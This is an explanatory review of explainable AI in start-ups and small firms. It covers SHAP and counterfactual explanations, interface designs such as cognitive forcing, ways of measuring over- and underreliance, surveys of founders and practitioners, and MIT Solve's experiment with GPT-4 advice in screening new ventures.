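# Explainable AI in entrepreneurial organisations and the role of the human-AI interface

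## Explanations, interfaces and overrides in entrepreneurial firms

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that show people why an AI system gave a particular output, or how the system works in general. In business, the explanation usually appears beside a recommendation. For example, lending software shows the default risk next to a loan application and lists the facts that raised it. A planning tool recommends that a shop stock forty coats and lists last winter's sales as the main reason. The user then follows the recommendation or overrides it, and an override is productive when the recommendation was wrong.

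The human-AI interface consists of what the system shows on the screen, in what order and form, and what the person can question or change. Explanations are one part of it. The interface and its explanations work well if people follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call calibrated reliance. Overreliance means following wrong recommendations, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. An older line of research concentrated on algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms people. Much of the recent work on explanations focuses on overreliance instead.

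### What is different about an entrepreneurial firm

An entrepreneurial organisation is a start-up, a small growing firm or a new venture inside a larger firm. It makes decisions under high uncertainty, with few staff and little data.

The shortage of data gives a young firm more reason to expect errors from its model and makes those errors harder to count. A bank with 200,000 past loans can check how often its risk scores proved accurate for applicants like the one on the screen. A lender in its first year cannot, and it probably uses a model that a vendor trained on other firms' customers. *Opening the black box* (Camilleri, 2026), a review of sixty much-cited articles on XAI, identifies this mismatch between training data and real-world data as a source of error. The explanation on the screen may be the only evidence the lender's staff have about whether to believe a given output.

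Most small firms buy their AI ready-made. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) surveyed 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in twelve countries for the OECD. Among the firms that answered on the kind of AI they used, 75% had off-the-shelf tools and 5% had customised ones. Firms with customised AI used it most often to predict demand (39%). The sample came from customers of online platforms, leans heavily towards Japan and retail, and does not represent small firms in general; 15% of respondents were start-ups founded since 2023. Still, the pattern is plausible. A firm that buys its AI also gets the vendor's explanations and interface, and often cannot change them.

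Specialists are scarce too. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, cites 2025 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Among firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, 70% gave a lack of expertise as a reason. The figures exclude firms with fewer than ten people, where the shortage is probably greatest. When firms in the OECD survey needed digital skills, 32% searched the internet, 29% hired consultants, 24% asked people they knew and 21% asked a generative AI tool. Such a firm may have nobody who can read a chart that a data scientist would understand at a glance.

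Three-quarters of the OECD respondents were self-employed or had at most nine employees, and in a business of that size the founder often reads the AI's output, makes the decision and answers for the loss. This could help. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) draws on older findings that people weigh information more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. But nobody checks the founder's overrides, and 38% of the OECD respondents lacked time for training. Apart from interviews with people in entrepreneurial organisations, researchers have hardly studied explanations inside such firms, and most of what they know about reliance comes from laboratory tasks.

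### The main kinds of explanation

The simplest option is an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation because a person can follow it from input to output. For example, a lender might deduct 20 points for each missed payment and refuse anyone who ends below 60. Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe such a model as its own best explanation in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A black-box model is one whose workings the user cannot follow, though in experiments the term also covers a recommendation that people see without reasons. A black box needs a separate method to explain its output afterwards, and this post-hoc explanation is usually an approximation.

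Feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the model's output. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known version, SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the gain is the difference between the model's prediction for a given case and its average prediction.

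A lender's model might predict a 10% default risk for an applicant before it is given two facts, late payments and low income. Adding only the late payments raises the prediction to 22%, adding only the low income raises it to 14%, and adding both raises it to 30%. How much of the 20-point rise is due to each fact depends on which is added first, so the Shapley rule averages each fact's contribution over both orders.

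| Order | Late payments add | Low income adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 22 − 10 = 12 | 30 − 22 = 8 | 20 |
| Low income first | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 |
| Average | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The applicant's screen would therefore show 14 points for late payments and 6 for low income. Late payments alone add 12 points and low income alone adds 4. The remaining 4 of the 20 points arise only when both are present, and the averaging splits them equally.

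For any number of inputs, the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* runs over every group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *f* is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in the group. With two inputs each bracket has a weight of one half, as in the table. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up shares in this way, only this rule meets three conditions: the shares sum to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input whose contribution to the model grows never loses share.

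Two cautions apply when a business reads such a chart. First, ten inputs already make 1,024 possible groups, so software estimates the shares, and the common shortcuts assume that the inputs are independent of one another, which late payments and low income plainly are not. Second, the 14 points compare a known record of late payments with an unknown record, not a clean one, so a loan officer should not tell the applicant that paying on time would cut the risk by 14 points.

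LIME, a slightly older method, calculates its shares by making many altered copies of the case, running them through the model, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. The copies closest to the original case count most. If the model predicts that a customer will cancel a subscription, the formula might put most of the weight on three unanswered support tickets. Lundberg and Lee point out that with LIME's usual settings the shares need not add up to the prediction.

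Someone who has been refused a loan may care less about how much each input contributed to the score than about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation provides this, for example "approved if income were 3,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement of which input values would have produced a different score with everything else constant, ideally with as small a change as possible. They add that several counterfactuals may be more useful than the single closest one, since the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter. The method does not require access to the model's internals, so a small firm with a bought-in system can produce rough counterfactuals by changing one field at a time, if the vendor lets it resubmit cases. These describe only how the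 model behaves, not whether a borrower with a higher income would actually repay.

For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. For example, a pottery firm's inspection camera flags a cup and marks the area around a hairline crack in red. Finally, a narrative explanation gives reasons in prose written by a language model. An investor's screening tool might reject a pitch and comment that the plan doesn't identify a paying customer. Narrative explanations are the easiest kind to read but the hardest to check, because the prose may not describe how the output was produced. They can also persuade people regardless of their merit. This risk is relevant to the screening of new ventures at MIT Solve, a programme of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

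### Choices on the screen

The same explanation can work quite differently on two screens. Four choices recur:

- whether the person records a decision before seeing the system's output;
- whether the explanation is visible from the start or the person must open it;
- whether the screen displays the system's confidence, such as "82% sure";
- how hard an override is: one click, a written reason, or a manager's approval.

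Having people decide before they see the AI's answer has the best support. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen that compared several designs and found that people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision on their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and also found cognitive forcing among the measures that improved reliance. They found no effect for explanations that list each input's share, for explanations by example, or for displaying the AI's uncertainty. Some of these findings rest on very few experiments, and the one on uncertainty rests on a single study, so this evidence does not justify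 removing confidence figures from a firm's screens.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) summarises earlier research in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but required more effort from users. That effort may be acceptable for two hiring decisions a month but not for sixty reorders in a morning. A firm can introduce cognitive forcing without its vendor's help, for example by having the founder write down an answer before opening the AI tool.

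Most explanations people see are still static, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies. They stay on the screen whether or not anyone reads them. An explanation that the user has to open takes an extra click, but it gives the firm a record of who opened it.

The effort of an override deserves more attention. If a form demands a written reason for each override and none for agreement, agreeing is easier, and busy people will do it. Matschak and colleagues propose making agreement take some effort too, with on-screen prompts that request a reason when someone abandons their own first judgement in favour of the AI's and remind them that the final decision is theirs. They did not test either idea.

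### Measuring reliance

Suppose a reviewer in a small lending firm decides 100 yes-or-no cases with recommendations from an AI. The AI is right in 80 cases. The reviewer follows 76 of the right recommendations and overrides 5 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Agreement is 91%, and accuracy is 81%, from 76 correct acceptances and 5 correct overrides. Of the 9 overrides, 5 are productive. Underreliance is low, since the firm overrides only 4 of the 80 correct recommendations (5%), but it accepts 15 of the 20 wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 75%. The firm makes one more correct decision than it would have by accepting every recommendation.

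Agreement with an AI's recommendations is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. A reviewer who accepts them all scores 100% agreement and 80% accuracy. Another who follows only 70 of the 80 right recommendations, but catches 15 of the 20 errors, scores 75% agreement and 85% accuracy. A manager who looks only at agreement would prefer the first reviewer. The share of productive overrides can also mislead on its own, because a reviewer who overrides only once, correctly, has a perfect record but misses 19 errors.

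The table doesn't show what the reviewer would have done without the AI. To find out, researchers usually ask for a decision before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. Suppose the reviewer was at first right in 70 of the 100 cases, made up of 60 where the AI was right and 10 where it was wrong. After seeing the advice, the reviewer corrects 16 of the 20 mistakes that the AI could have put right. That share, 80%, is called relative AI reliance. The reviewer also keeps 5 of the 10 right answers that the AI contradicted, a relative self-reliance of 50%. The total is still 81 right decisions (70 plus 16 minus 5). Of the 15 wrong recommendations that the reviewer followed, 10 matched mistakes the reviewer had already made unaided, and 5 led the reviewer to abandon a right answer. Changing the interface may help prevent the 5, while the 10 more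 likely call for better data or a second reviewer.

Having participants decide before they see the recommendation is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so these experiments probably show people being more careful than usual. Staff who see the recommendation at the top of the screen from the start may well rely on it more.

Another measure is the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. For quantities, the weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first figure towards the AI's, as a share of the gap between them. A shop owner who planned to order 100 units, saw a recommendation of 200 and ordered 150 has a weight of one half. Both measures describe behaviour, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates them from the harder problem of measuring whether the reliance was appropriate, which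 requires knowing the right answer.

An experimenter in a laboratory knows whether an override was correct, but a firm often never finds out, because a refused borrower has no chance to repay and a rejected candidate does good or bad work somewhere else. Start-ups also have few overrides to learn from. With nine overrides, one different outcome changes the share of overrides that were productive by 11 percentage points, and a start-up may need months to collect nine.

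### Why stated trust misleads

One shortcut around these difficulties is to ask users whether they trust the system. Another is to test whether people understand an explanation well enough to predict what the AI will do. Researchers call this test a proxy task because it stands in for the decision people would really make.

Buçinca and colleagues tested both shortcuts with photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one online experiment, 183 people did the proxy task, which was to predict the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the plates themselves. Most saw the AI's recommendations and explanations, while smaller groups saw only the recommendations or had no AI.

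In the proxy task, 58% of people trusted the version with example plates more and 62% would rather have worked with it. In the real task, 65% put more trust in the version with the ingredient list. But when the recommendation was wrong, people still reached the right answer 63% of the time with example plates and 48% with the ingredient list, which amounts to overreliance of 37% and 52%. A firm that chose its interface by asking users of the real task which one they trusted more would have picked the one that produced more overreliance.

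In that experiment, overall accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with a recommendation alone and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. But the AI achieved about 74% on its own. A later meta-analysis, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that AI assistance improved performance but that explanations added no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to follow the advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

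In the 2020 paper's third, smaller study, eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example plates, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations than they otherwise would have. Asking a handful of customers to talk through a screen is a standard way to test it, but it may show how attentive people use the product rather than how hurried ones do.

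More recent results help explain why trust is a weak signal. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement, and agreement does not measure accuracy. People who used the underlying evidence trusted the system less, and some said they checked because they did not trust it. A low trust score may therefore come from users who check the evidence, as a firm would want them to.

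Matschak and colleagues studied how explanations affect trust and the sense of responsibility. They asked 200 people to judge, over twelve rounds, whether used cars were worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. All of them received an AI's advice, and about half also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers had altered some of the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time. Participants who saw explanations found the system more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the system transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these were associated with more such cases. These indirect associations were stronger than the direct one, so perceived transparency was associated with more of these errors overall.

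This evidence is only suggestive. The experimenters assigned the explanations at random, but the links from transparency to trust, responsibility and behaviour are associations among participants' own answers and choices. The simple correlation between seeing an explanation and giving up a right answer was only about 0.1. The AI was also wrong half the time, which is a harsher test than most commercial products would present, and no participant stood to lose money on a car. A founder can lose money and cannot easily blame the software, so the shift of responsibility may be weaker among founders, though it may be stronger among their employees.

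It is not yet known whether a founder's knowledge of the business gives further protection. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience. The review cites only one study in which domain knowledge affected appropriate reliance, and the effect was negative.

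## What entrepreneurs and practitioners report

Most of what researchers know about founders and AI explanations comes from asking people. *Deploying explainable AI in entrepreneurial organizations* (Chaudhary, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) addresses the subject most directly, examining how entrepreneurial organisations adopt AI when the people in and around them expect to understand its decisions.

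The study is qualitative and abductive, meaning the researchers move back and forth between data and theory. For example, a researcher might notice that several founders ignore a risk score until they have discussed the reasons with a co-founder. She might guess that founders use explanations mainly to settle arguments, then return to the founders who work alone and have no co-founder to argue with. If they value explanations just as much, she needs to revise her guess. This approach suits a subject with little theory of its own. It produces possible accounts of what is happening, but doesn't estimate how common or how large an effect is.

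The article is behind a paywall, and its public abstract doesn't give the number of firms or people in the study. The abstract reports that explainable AI enables entrepreneurial organisations to align their decision-making, and that the human-AI interface is crucial for using AI recommendations.

"Align" could mean that colleagues agree more with each other, or that their decisions fit the firm's goals better. A start-up would welcome either, but agreement can also hide mistakes. Suppose two founders receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. They accept any recommendation they agree on and argue about the rest. Without explanations, they argue about 25 and catch 10 of the 20 errors. With explanations, they argue about 8 and catch 4. If they never override a right recommendation, their right decisions fall from 90 to 84, yet both founders could truthfully tell an interviewer that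 the explanations had aligned their decisions. Explanations could also have the opposite effect, if the founders argued over a weak reason shown on the screen when they would have accepted a score alone.

The second finding, that the interface is crucial, fits the experiments on cognitive forcing, where the order of the steps on the screen changed how people relied on the advice. But founders can't tell from this finding which part of the interface to change.

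### Inside one start-up

In *Artificial intelligence and new venture creation*, D'Angelo, Cavallo and colleagues (2026) followed a single start-up they call Alpha, which was building a platform to help job seekers write résumés and LinkedIn posts. Over about seven months, they held 16 interviews, averaging 63 minutes, with the two founders and four outside advisers. They also read meeting minutes, emails and presentations.

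The founders had backgrounds in corporate storytelling and brand communication and used generative AI heavily while developing and testing their idea. Consultants on ordinary supplier contracts helped them keep up with the technology. This arrangement is probably common, since many firms in the OECD survey also turned to consultants for digital skills. In such a firm, the founder may learn about the AI's strengths and weaknesses from an adviser and never look for them in the interface.

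D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that AI acted as an additional entrepreneurial agent at Alpha, able to think through problems as well as carry out complex tasks. They see exchanging questions and answers with it as a way for founders to connect ideas and learn. A chat interface of this kind lets a founder ask "why?" as often as she likes, but the reply is a narrative explanation, which she can't easily check.

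The researchers asked founders for specific moments when AI had challenged or supported their thinking, and asked how human judgement and AI suggestions had interacted when the founders tested their idea. These questions are good for learning how founders experience an override, but they can't establish whether the override was productive, especially in a venture so young that nobody yet knows whether the idea will work.

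In their introduction, D'Angelo and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues, probably the same one, for the claim that AI makes decision-making more reliable. The abstract reports alignment, which is a weaker claim because two founders can be aligned on a bad decision.

### A survey of social entrepreneurs

In a larger, quantitative study, *Social Entrepreneurial Marketing and Innovation in B2B Services*, Olan, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in AI, in services that firms sell to other firms (B2B), or in social entrepreneurship, which combines a social aim with earning money. Of 401 people who took part online, 295 completed the questionnaire. The abstract describes them as entrepreneurial businesses, but the method section describes individual AI experts, B2B experts and social entrepreneurs. Olan and colleagues particularly sought professionals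 and researchers with at least five years' experience. The article does not break down the 295 by group, so the number of working entrepreneurs among them is unclear.

The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together, so the outcome of one can be a cause in the next. In their five-variable model, entrepreneurial orientation, which usually means a firm's readiness to innovate and take risks, leads to digital activities and to XAI. XAI leads to B2B marketing, which leads to resilience, the ability to adapt to shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

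| From | To | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurial orientation | Digital activities | 0.660 |
| Digital activities | XAI | 0.344 |
| Entrepreneurial orientation | XAI | 0.496 |
| XAI | B2B marketing | 0.861 |
| B2B marketing | Resilience | 0.739 |

A standardised coefficient of 0.861 means that a respondent who scored one standard deviation higher on XAI scored, on average, 0.861 standard deviations higher on B2B marketing. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the indirect link. The indirect link from XAI to resilience, through B2B marketing, is 0.861 × 0.739, or about 0.64. Entrepreneurial orientation is linked to XAI both directly (0.496) and through digital activities (0.660 × 0.344, or about 0.23), for a total of about 0.72.

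These coefficients are very large for business research, and there are several reasons to doubt that they measure the effect of explanations. The most basic is that the researchers' working definition of XAI covers a robust and efficient XAI infrastructure and a cooperative way of learning. A firm with good software and trusting partners could score highly even if nobody had ever read an explanation alongside a recommendation.

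Each respondent also rated everything in the same questionnaire. Respondents enthusiastic about new technology may rate XAI, marketing and resilience all highly, and that alone would produce strong links between the three. The article also describes the rating scale inconsistently, calling it a seven-point scale but giving answers from 1 to 5.

Olan and colleagues describe the links as causal and point to the model's good fit. But the model uses 14 parameters to reproduce only 15 variances and covariances among five variables, and a model that flexible will nearly always fit well. The researchers added some of the parameters after their software indicated that these would improve the fit. Firms with successful marketing also have more money to spend on AI, so a model in which marketing influences XAI might fit equally well, and the article reports no comparison with one. The researchers call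 for studies that follow firms over time, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The paper's introduction describes entrepreneurial involvement as a mediator between XAI and value creation. The fitted model can't support this, because it places entrepreneurial orientation before XAI and omits value creation. The survey is reasonable evidence that people who think well of XAI also think well of their marketing and resilience, but it doesn't show what would happen if a small firm bought software with better explanations.

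### The people who build the systems

People who build AI systems see what it takes to provide explanations, which buyers rarely do. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, one Swiss and one Nigerian. Nine of the 14 worked for companies that supply AI to others, for uses such as demand forecasting, e-commerce and real estate. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and referrals, and the article does not give the companies' sizes, so the interviews are relevant to small firms mainly as a view from the vendor's side.

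The drawback participants raised most often was the risk to security and privacy, which nine of them mentioned. One described a system that detects car insurance fraud. If the insurer explains in detail why it flagged a claim, fraudsters learn what to leave out next time. A start-up that lends money has the same problem with counterfactual explanations, at least where applicants can change an input without becoming more likely to repay.

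Seven mentioned a loss of accuracy, and one of them said that "better explainability leads to poor results". A firm loses accuracy if it replaces a complex model with a simpler one that people can follow, but SHAP and LIME explain a model's predictions without changing them. In a young firm with a few hundred records, even switching to a simple model may reduce accuracy only slightly, because complex models need a lot of data to outperform simple ones.

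Six mentioned slower systems, more computing and more development work. Post-hoc methods do slow systems down and need more computing, because they run the model many times to explain one output. This hardly matters for a lender with ten applications a day, but it might for a shop that wants a reason beside each of 50,000 stock recommendations.

Ten participants named communication with people without a technical background as a difficulty. "The knowledge gap is the biggest gripe in the industry," said one, who worked on real estate. Participants used SHAP and LIME mainly to explain models to technical colleagues and had no standard method for end users. Some built their own dashboards or offered what-if explanations. One thought the inner workings would overwhelm users and suggested giving them performance measures they could understand, such as how often the system raises a false alarm.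 That seems sensible for a small firm, because a shop owner who knows that the tool over-orders coats one time in five has a reason to check the coat orders. A chart showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction may not give the owner that reason.

Builders expressed their own doubts about these tools in older interviews. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) draws on 42 interviews, in which only one practitioner reported using explanation techniques in a live product to increase trustworthiness. Others distrusted the techniques because the explanations didn't always make sense, and one thought the explanations got worse as the number of inputs grew. Another preferred an interpretable model for an application under regulatory constraints. By 2024, the participants in Habiba and colleagues' study were using SHAP and LIME more readily, but seven of the 14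 still complained that there was no standard approach. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that research must put foundations ahead of ad-hoc methods.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, describes interpretability as something that people in different roles negotiate while they develop a model. A four-person firm that buys ready-made software has no part in that negotiation. Clark (2026) reports in *FSB Calls For AI "Model Cards" For Small Firms* that the UK's Federation of Small Businesses wants small firms to get model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose and weaknesses. These would be a partial remedy, because they would help a founder choose a tool but wouldn't explain why the tool rejected a particular customer.

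### Small-business leaders

Enough small firms now use AI for surveys to ask them about explanations. In June 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics found that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Is AI really helping your SMB?* reported a survey in which 25% of business leaders struggled to explain AI outputs to stakeholders such as investors and customers, and only 22% could do so easily. The article credits Startups.co.uk, a British website for founders, and gives no sample size. The figures probably come from a survey that Startups.co.uk ran with Sage, an accounting software company, and that O'Sullivan (2026) describes in *Business founders don't trust AI, yet half are leaking sensitive data anyway*. It covered more than 400 founders, owners and senior executives of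 UK start-ups. Neither article describes how the organisers chose the respondents, and even in a random sample of 400, the 25% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The finding is still worrying because, according to TechRadar, 37% of these firms used AI to automate payments to suppliers and 32% used it for audit and compliance. Employees reported similar trouble in a UK survey described in Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster*, where 32% could not understand or explain to stakeholders how outputs came about.

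However, people can explain an output without knowing whether it is right. A founder who repeats a chatbot's reasons to an investor may count herself among the 22% who explain outputs easily, while one who has noticed that the reasons are flawed may say she struggles. The low percentage could therefore partly reflect users who examine outputs closely, as low trust sometimes does.

Sage also sponsored a larger survey by the research firm IDC, which telephoned 2,275 senior finance staff in February 2026. They worked in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees, so the survey left out the smallest firms. According to *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* (2026), 71% would reject a 99% accurate tool if it did not explain its results. More than half of the organisations would pay extra to see more of how AI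 reaches its decisions. Sage sells finance software that it advertises as explainable, so it benefits from both results.

The 71% comes from a hypothetical question, and acting on it could be expensive. Suppose a firm processes 1,000 invoices. The unexplained tool gets 10 wrong. A rival tool provides explanations but is only 95% accurate, so it gets 50 wrong. To do better with the rival, staff would have to catch more than 40 of its 50 errors without overriding any right answers. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with food photographs, people who were given explanations overcame at most 63% of the AI's errors. Accountants may do better on invoices, but catching more than 80% of the errors would be hard.

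Firms still have good reasons to insist on an explanation. A finance director has to show an auditor where a figure came from, whether or not it is right. A small firm also rarely knows that its tool is 99% accurate, because it has only the vendor's word for it, but it can at least check an explanation.

However, finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs, according to the same press release. In *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026), 26% of respondents say that explaining outputs to stakeholders uses up the productivity gains they expected from AI. Sage attributes this work to opaque tools. Better explanations might well reduce it, although they also take time to read, and the survey did not compare firms with and without them.

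In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 84% of businesses that use AI reported at least some human input or checking of outputs. Opinion surveys cannot measure how many errors those checks catch. To measure that, researchers have to record what people decide with and without an explanation and compare those decisions with a known right answer or a later result, as experiments at MIT Solve and the fashion company Tapestry have begun to do.

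## Screening new ventures at MIT Solve

MIT Solve connects start-ups that work on social problems to funding and support. It runs yearly competitions called Global Challenges, which attracted more than 2,200 applications in 2024. Staff screen out about half. External judges score the rest and choose finalists, who pitch to a panel. Winners receive $10,000, nine months of support and access to further funding.

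MIT Solve was receiving more applications than its staff had time to screen. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe a field experiment in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, assisted the screeners. Between April and June 2024, 228 people made 3,002 decisions on 48 submissions, which the researchers picked at random from the 531 entries to that year's Global Health Equity Challenge. Although MIT Solve is not an entrepreneurial firm, its screeners do much the same job as staff at an accelerator or a small investment fund, who judge young ventures quickly and from little information.

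### The task and the screen

MIT Solve's screeners normally work through five questions in order and reject a submission at the first "no".

| Criterion | Question | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible? | Subjective |
| 2 | Is the solution at least a prototype? | Objective |
| 3 | Does it address the challenge? | Objective |
| 4 | Is it powered by technology? | Objective |
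| 5 | Is it good enough to be worth an external reviewer's time? | Subjective |

The labels in the last column come from interviews with MIT Solve's staff and regular screeners, and they are not clear-cut. For criterion 4, the researchers told GPT-4 to answer "no" if the solution would still work without its technology. People could easily disagree about whether a nurse-training scheme that comes with a phone app would still work without the app.

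GPT-4 assessed each submission five times, once per criterion. Each prompt contained the challenge description, one submission from 2023 that had passed the criterion, one that had failed it, and the new submission. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and then gave a percentage for how likely the submission was to meet the criterion. The researchers set the pass mark at 75% for every criterion. GPT-4 recommended 20 of the 48 submissions and rejected 28, 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

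This advice was deliberately strict. GPT-4 was prompted to pass only submissions that clearly met the criterion, and the researchers chose the pass mark because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. A submission that scored 74% on one criterion and 95% on the other four was recommended for rejection. Lane and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary and warn that the percentages are not true probabilities.

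The 72 expert screeners were 20 members of MIT Solve's staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. The 156 community screeners were 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 students and recent graduates from an international leadership programme. Each person worked in two of three conditions, in random order, and judged 5 to 15 submissions in each:

- no advice from the AI;
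- a recommendation to pass or fail on each criterion, without reasons (the black-box condition);
- the same recommendations with a narrative explanation of about 200 words per criterion.

The web application displayed the full submission and a countdown of two and a half minutes. A separate tab held an AI-written summary, apparently in all three conditions, so even screeners without advice may have had some help from AI. Screeners chose pass or fail, named the criterion behind any rejection and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They didn't have to record their own view before seeing the advice, but in interviews afterwards several suggested making this a requirement.

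### How the advice changed decisions

Screeners passed 68% of submissions without AI advice, 62% with a bare recommendation and 57% with a narrative. Across both kinds of advice, the AI made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission. If MIT Solve screened all 531 health entries at these rates, about 361, 329 or 303 of them, respectively, would reach its judges.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of recommendation. The table gives the share of submissions that screeners passed.

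| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice | Recommendation only | With narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Narratives mattered only in the bottom row, where they made people about 12 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than a recommendation alone did. This is plausible, because a screener can check whether a venture has a prototype, but whether it is worth a reviewer's time is a matter of opinion, which a fluent argument can sway.

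Screeners who followed GPT-4's advice did not always accept its reasons. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on objective criteria and gave a narrative, nearly half of the screeners who also rejected it named a subjective criterion instead. But when GPT-4 rejected a submission on subjective criteria, screeners who saw its advice were more likely to do the same. They rejected these submissions on subjective grounds about 11% of the time without advice, 34% with a bare recommendation and 43% with a narrative.

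Experts were sceptical of GPT-4's arguments in favour of a venture but much less so of its arguments against one. When GPT-4 recommended passing a submission, a narrative made experts only about 3 points more likely to pass it than they were without advice, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, compared with 16 points for community screeners. When GPT-4 recommended a rejection on subjective grounds, a narrative made experts 27 points more likely to reject, compared with 12 points for a bare recommendation. Adding the narrative to the recommendation increased the effect by 14 points among experts and 11 among community screeners. "Expert" here means someone connected with MIT Solve, who might know a lot about screening but little about health care.

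### Three readings of one experiment

The researchers have revised their account of the experiment twice. Early coverage of the 2024 version favoured narratives. *The Future of Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, described them as particularly effective because screeners were more likely to follow them, but compliance alone does not show that decisions improved.

The 2024 version did include a test of quality in its supplementary analyses. MIT Solve judges separately rated the 48 submissions for alignment with the challenge, innovativeness, feasibility and impact, and each judge rated six. A good screener passes the submissions that judges rate highly and rejects the others, so the gap between the average ratings of passed and rejected submissions indicates the quality of screening. The gaps below are calculated from the regression results.

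| Judges' rating | No advice | Recommendation only | With narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Lane and colleagues concluded that people given recommendations alone selected better submissions than people given narratives or no advice. The advantage over no advice is fairly clear, but the advantage over narratives is not, because the gaps differ by at most 0.07, the estimates have standard errors of about 0.05, and narratives come out slightly ahead on feasibility. The analysis also counts 3,002 decisions, but they cover only 48 submissions.

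In the second version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported that screeners with AI were 19 points more likely to agree with its recommendations. This is consistent with the 9 points in the 2024 version. For 100 decisions with narratives, and the same mix of recommendations as in the experiment, the table of pass rates implies about 4.4 more passes where GPT-4 recommended passing and 15.5 more rejections where it recommended rejecting. That makes about 11 more rejections on net, and about 20 more agreements in total. The pattern is the same for recommendations without narratives, but the numbers are smaller.

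The 2025 version found that screening quality was higher in both AI conditions than in unaided screening, but no higher with narratives than with recommendations alone. It also warned that narratives might lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

By August 2026 the conclusion had become firmer. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the newest version as finding that black-box recommendations improve decision quality and narrative explanations do not. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, published by the technology company Okoone, gives a longer account, in which four human experts' verdicts are the standard for each decision. Neither article states how much quality improved.

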